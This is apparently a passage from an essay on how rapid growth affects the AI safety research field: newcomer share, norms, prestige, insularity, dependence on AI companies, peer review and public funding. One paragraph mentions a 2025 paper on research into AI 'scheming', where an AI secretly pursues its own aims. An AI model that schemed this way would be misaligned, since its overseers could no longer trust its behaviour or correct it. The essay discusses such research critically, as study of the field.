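Citations could help settle whether growth has already fixed researchers' attention on the old agendas. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) suggests measuring "citation churn", the turnover in which papers a field cites over time. This could be calculated for the 2,328 safety papers to see whether churn has fallen as the number of papers has risen. High churn would at least count against the idea that attention is fixed, but low churn would be hard to interpret by itself, because a field may keep citing the same papers either because it is stuck or because they were right.

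In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving studied the history of fields as different as bioethics, cryonics and the conservative legal movement in the United States. He concluded that the obvious ways to build a young field, such as paying for fellowships, conferences and professorships, have often worked. This supports the people who expect alignment to keep growing, but he studied how fields grow, and a field can grow quickly while doing poor research. His cases are also too few and too varied to show what rate of growth is too fast.

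Molecular nanotechnology, another of his cases, comes closest to what Wentworth fears. In the 1980s, Eric Drexler popularised the idea of machines that build things atom by atom. When the US government began a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, most of the money went to materials and chemistry at very small scales. Much of that work was good science, but it did little to answer whether such machines could be built. Something similar could happen to alignment if most people who publish work labelled as alignment come from ordinary machine learning and continue to pursue the questions they worked on there.

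## How rapid growth affects norms, membership and independence

When only a few dozen people worked on the risks of advanced AI, they had little need for formal rules about research. They knew one another and read the same work, so anyone who exaggerated a result would soon hear about it from colleagues whose help they might need for their next job or grant.

The Alignment Forum suited this way of working. In 2018 its founders, quoted in a wiki entry by Pablo (2022), said that two decades earlier they might have built a journal or a conference. They thought an online forum would help the field form good standards because it allowed faster and more thorough peer review. To become members, authors have to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong, a larger forum. Having a job in alignment isn't enough, according to Transformer.

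### When newcomers outnumber experienced members

Informal correction works only if newcomers meet experienced people. If each person can keep up with about 100 colleagues, everyone in a field of 50 can know everyone else, but in a field of 1,100 each person knows only about one in eleven of the others. In the larger field, most people who read a paper don't know whether its author's earlier claims held up.

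Growth also changes who does the correcting. If 5% of members leave each year, whatever their experience, and everyone who joins is new to the field, then

share with at least two years' experience = 0.95² ÷ (1 + growth rate)²

| Growth per year | Members with less than two years' experience |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 100% | 77% |

Newcomers become the majority once a field grows by more than about 34% a year. Technical AI safety is probably growing by 20 to 25% a year, which would make roughly two in five of its researchers newcomers.

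When a field has few newcomers, one who overstates a result hears from several experienced colleagues and learns what the field expects. As the share of newcomers rises, the first reply more often comes from someone who arrived a few months earlier and also overstates results. Experienced people get tired of repeating themselves and move their discussions to private documents and small meetings, so new arrivals mostly see and copy each other's behaviour.

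Early internet users called the constant arrival of newcomers "eternal September". Every September, new students joined the online discussion groups and took a while to learn the manners, but they were a minority. Around 1993, large numbers of new users began arriving all year round. One student organiser in effective altruism concluded that a community can grow only as fast as it can teach its culture. Growing too slowly does gradual harm, but a community whose standards have fallen may never recover them. Money can add to the pressure. *EA culture is special; we should proceed with intentionality*, written after effective altruism had received a lot of new funding, urged organisers to consider how their recruitment would affect the community's health years later.

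The clearest example is Anthropic. Most of its early employees belonged to the AI safety community, and it now has more than 5,000 staff. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Anthropic says it remains true to its original vision. The evidence comes from only five people, and growth may not be the main cause, since a company preparing to sell shares has other reasons to change.

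### Prestige, pay and motives

By late 2025, applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. A programme that pays well and often leads to a job at an AI company will attract some people who mainly want the job.

In a forum debate about growth, one researcher said they would help anyone who sincerely wanted to work on AI safety, regardless of skill, because there was plenty to do, but they distrusted growth through incentives. In their account, a field attracts people first by finding interesting problems and then by solving some of them, which gives it credibility and prestige. Prestige brings in people who don't much care about the problem. It can also tempt those who do care, and are already doing useful work, to pursue status instead.

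The other participant in the debate was less worried about prestige. They argued that it would draw in people who want to work on safety for good reasons but are too agreeable to take up a subject before it is respectable. They also thought the field would need prestige for other purposes, so it would have to learn to live with the effects.

Another commenter said that people in a field without agreed standards could pursue status by announcing a new research direction, inventing terminology, using mathematics that impresses readers without proving anything useful, or seeking insiders' approval. The commenter thought many researchers would avoid this because they believe the problem is too important to distract others from promising work.

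But researchers don't need to share motives to do good work. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on why someone wrote it, and someone who wants a prize may check an experiment as carefully as someone who fears human extinction. Żurek points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that less committed fellows are more likely to leave the field, but that a programme makes more difference with those who stay, because they would otherwise have done something else.

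Motives matter more when others can't easily check a decision, such as when a research lead chooses an agenda or an employee decides whether to publish a result that would embarrass their employer. It seems sensible to expect commitment from people in these positions and to worry less about everyone else's.

If many applicants hide their disagreements, as Arthur did at MIRI's workshop, a programme that tries to admit people who care about the problem will end up admitting people who agree with the staff.

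### A field that is too closed

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how someone can remain part of one community for most of their career. A student joins a campus group, reads the books it recommends, decides on a career in AI safety and takes a job at an AI company. In the evenings they read research on the community's forums. The study traces how career advice, forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another, and how members bring the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

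Many people in the field live in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. This makes it easy to share results and find collaborators, but a person who publicly disagrees with a funder or an employer may also be disagreeing with many of the people they know. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* raises the concern that people who become deeply involved may lose touch with family, old friends and former colleagues, who could tell them how the field looks from outside.

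In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. These reasons are understandable for any one researcher, but if most of the field acts on them, it loses the readers most likely to notice a mistake that insiders share.

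Transformer gives two examples of what can go wrong. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods. And a 2025 paper compared research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes. The paper warned that researchers already worried about dangerous AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, especially when a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers. It still treats scheming as a serious risk.

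Informal review can give a post detailed criticism within days, while overworked conference reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT, a practice that the machine learning conference ICML has condemned. But according to *An Alignment Journal features and policies*, work posted only online often gets no deep expert review unless it is very popular. Fellows are mostly unknown, so they are among the least likely to get it.

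#### Which methods count

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) looked at a narrower kind of insularity. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research that collects data directly from people, such as through interviews, surveys and experiments. For example, a researcher can read a model's answers to measure how often it flatters users, but has to study the users to learn whether the flattery changes what they do.

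Technical researchers worked with other disciplines less often than governance researchers or those who study AI's effects in society ("sociotechnical" researchers). They also saw less advantage in studying people. Participants rated how useful different methods would be against several risks, and Bo and colleagues subtracted the rating for methods without human participants from the rating for methods with them. Their model implies these differences for serious risks:

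| | Present risk | Future risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical researchers | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Technical researchers | 0.42 | 0.09 |

So technical researchers still preferred studies of people when the risks were serious and present, but had almost no preference when the risks were in the future. That is partly reasonable, because nobody can observe how people will respond to an AI that doesn't exist yet.

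Cost also discourages such studies. One interviewee dropped an experiment that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. Mentors can be an obstacle too. One doctoral student described including the topics they cared about in a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research, because their supervisor wanted better benchmark scores.

Bo and colleagues write that current fellowships reflect the field's narrow methods, and they recommend adding tracks for research with people. However, they didn't measure what fellowships teach. They all do research with human participants, and they recruited interviewees mainly through one conference. Their interviewees were probably more sympathetic to such research than most. The recommendation is still sensible for alignment, because researchers can hardly find out what users intend without asking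 them.

#### People outside the main countries

A commenter on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that "talent" in the field usually means people in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Most fellowships and jobs are there, and the few that accept applicants from anywhere are for technical people. Another commenter complained that employers favour people with degrees from Western institutions.

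Two comments can't show how common the problem is, but other evidence is consistent with them. MATS's main programme takes place in Berkeley and London, and it can't arrange British visas. Bo and colleagues wanted a varied sample for their survey, but 91% of participants lived in North America or Europe. Remote programmes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp are easier to join, but they don't offer the contacts that people make in a shared office, and many employers hire through such contacts.

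The field probably loses good researchers this way. In governance it also loses knowledge, since someone who has worked in the Indian or Brazilian government knows things about it that a fellow in Washington won't learn from reading.

### Dependence on AI companies

AI companies supply many of the field's mentors, run fellowships and hire a good share of the graduates. They also recruit within the community. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for one effective altruism conference in early 2026. That was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab, according to Transformer.

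The case for working at these companies is that they build the systems that have to be safe. In 2025, Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explained why he was leaving the field's largest funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. A frontier company can set an example in testing for danger, publish credible evidence that a model is dangerous, and support regulation. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would like. He also thought a safety researcher's own work could do good even at a company that was harmful overall.

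*AI safety has 12 months left* suggests that employees who share a commitment to safety could also have real leverage as a group, because AI companies depend so heavily on their staff.

The case against safety researchers working at AI companies is that they make the companies stronger. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that alignment methods help companies turn models into products, and that a reputation for safety attracts idealistic people who then make models more capable. Managers can also move safety researchers to other work when competition increases. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* describes how Dario Amodei and other safety researchers at OpenAI trained progressively larger language models and helped work out how performance improves with scale.

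Training on human feedback shows why it is hard to decide between these views. Paul Christiano developed it at OpenAI to make models do what people want. It made them better aligned, but it also made them much easier to sell, which gave companies more reason to build bigger ones. How much harm a safety researcher does this way depends on whether the company would have found the method anyway, which is usually impossible to know.

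#### Whether people can still criticise

Dependence on companies can also limit what researchers say. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that most of their comments were about appearances. People avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

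Carlsmith negotiated better terms, under which he needs Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could leave. He still expected some pressure from colleagues, from owning shares and from working among people with similar views. He had published on AI for years before he joined, and few people coming out of a fellowship could ask for the same arrangement.

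Public criticism continues. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. But people who have left a company, or never wanted to work there, can speak more freely than a fellow looking for a first job, and nobody can count the criticisms that fellows kept to themselves.

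Donations from company staff may extend this pressure to nonprofits. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that an organisation loses its independence once it could no longer afford to publish findings that threaten its donors, even if it has no such findings yet. The essay predicts that by 2031, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and organisations that call for binding limits on AI companies will have grown more slowly than others. It will be wrong if most funding comes from outside the industry and critical findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic.

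Anthropic will also directly control some of the money, because it wholly owns the company that will hold its public benefit fund. Unlike a nonprofit foundation, that company doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns, although Anthropic has promised to report on its activities. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, said in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that nonprofits tend to adapt their programmes to "where the money is".

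### Peer review, universities and public money

A new Alignment Journal aims to provide the expert review that forum posts often lack. According to *An Alignment Journal coming soon*, the journal will pay reviewers, credit them by name and have them write a summary of each paper. Authors must post a preprint before submitting, so other researchers can read the work without waiting for review. The journal also invites negative results, which could help a fellow whose ambitious project failed for an interesting reason.

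The Alignment Journal's effect on insularity will be limited at first. The senior editors listed in *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, but also people from the field's own nonprofits and a team lead at Google DeepMind. The journal is mainly for theory and principled analysis. It will usually reject benchmarks and tests of models without a theoretical advance, and much of fellows' work is of this kind. It is also unlikely to review work on governance or on how people interact with AI, so it won't help the researchers whom Bo and colleagues found to be on the margins.

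University posts protect critics better, since a professor with a permanent job can criticize an AI company without losing a salary. Universities also have ethics boards for research with people, which many nonprofits and companies lack. One interviewee's nonprofit pays for student fellowships at universities for this reason. But a professor can discourage unfamiliar methods just as a fellowship mentor can, and a student usually depends on one professor for years. Bo and colleagues recommend joint supervision, which would give the student someone else to turn to.

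Independent institutes can examine the companies' models directly. METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. It announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, so refusing company money has not left it short of funds. The UK AI Security Institute has public funding and more than 100 technical staff. Both have hired people from frontier companies, which gives them expertise but close personal ties to the people they assess. They also need the companies' cooperation to test a model before release.

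Public grants could support people who don't want to depend on either companies or the field's usual donors. The largest recent example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants of up to £1 million.

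The project drew in researchers from well beyond the usual alignment community. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and researchers at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. The project did less to improve geographic balance, since its 60 projects come from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

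Some of the money is private. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. A company that pays into a shared fund has much less influence over researchers than their employer does, but a project meant to reduce dependence on AI companies would be stronger without their money.

The bigger weakness of this funding is that researchers can't count on it. The UK AI Security Institute had promised a second round for summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A single round of grants gives a university little reason to hire an alignment professor, because it has to plan for decades of salary.
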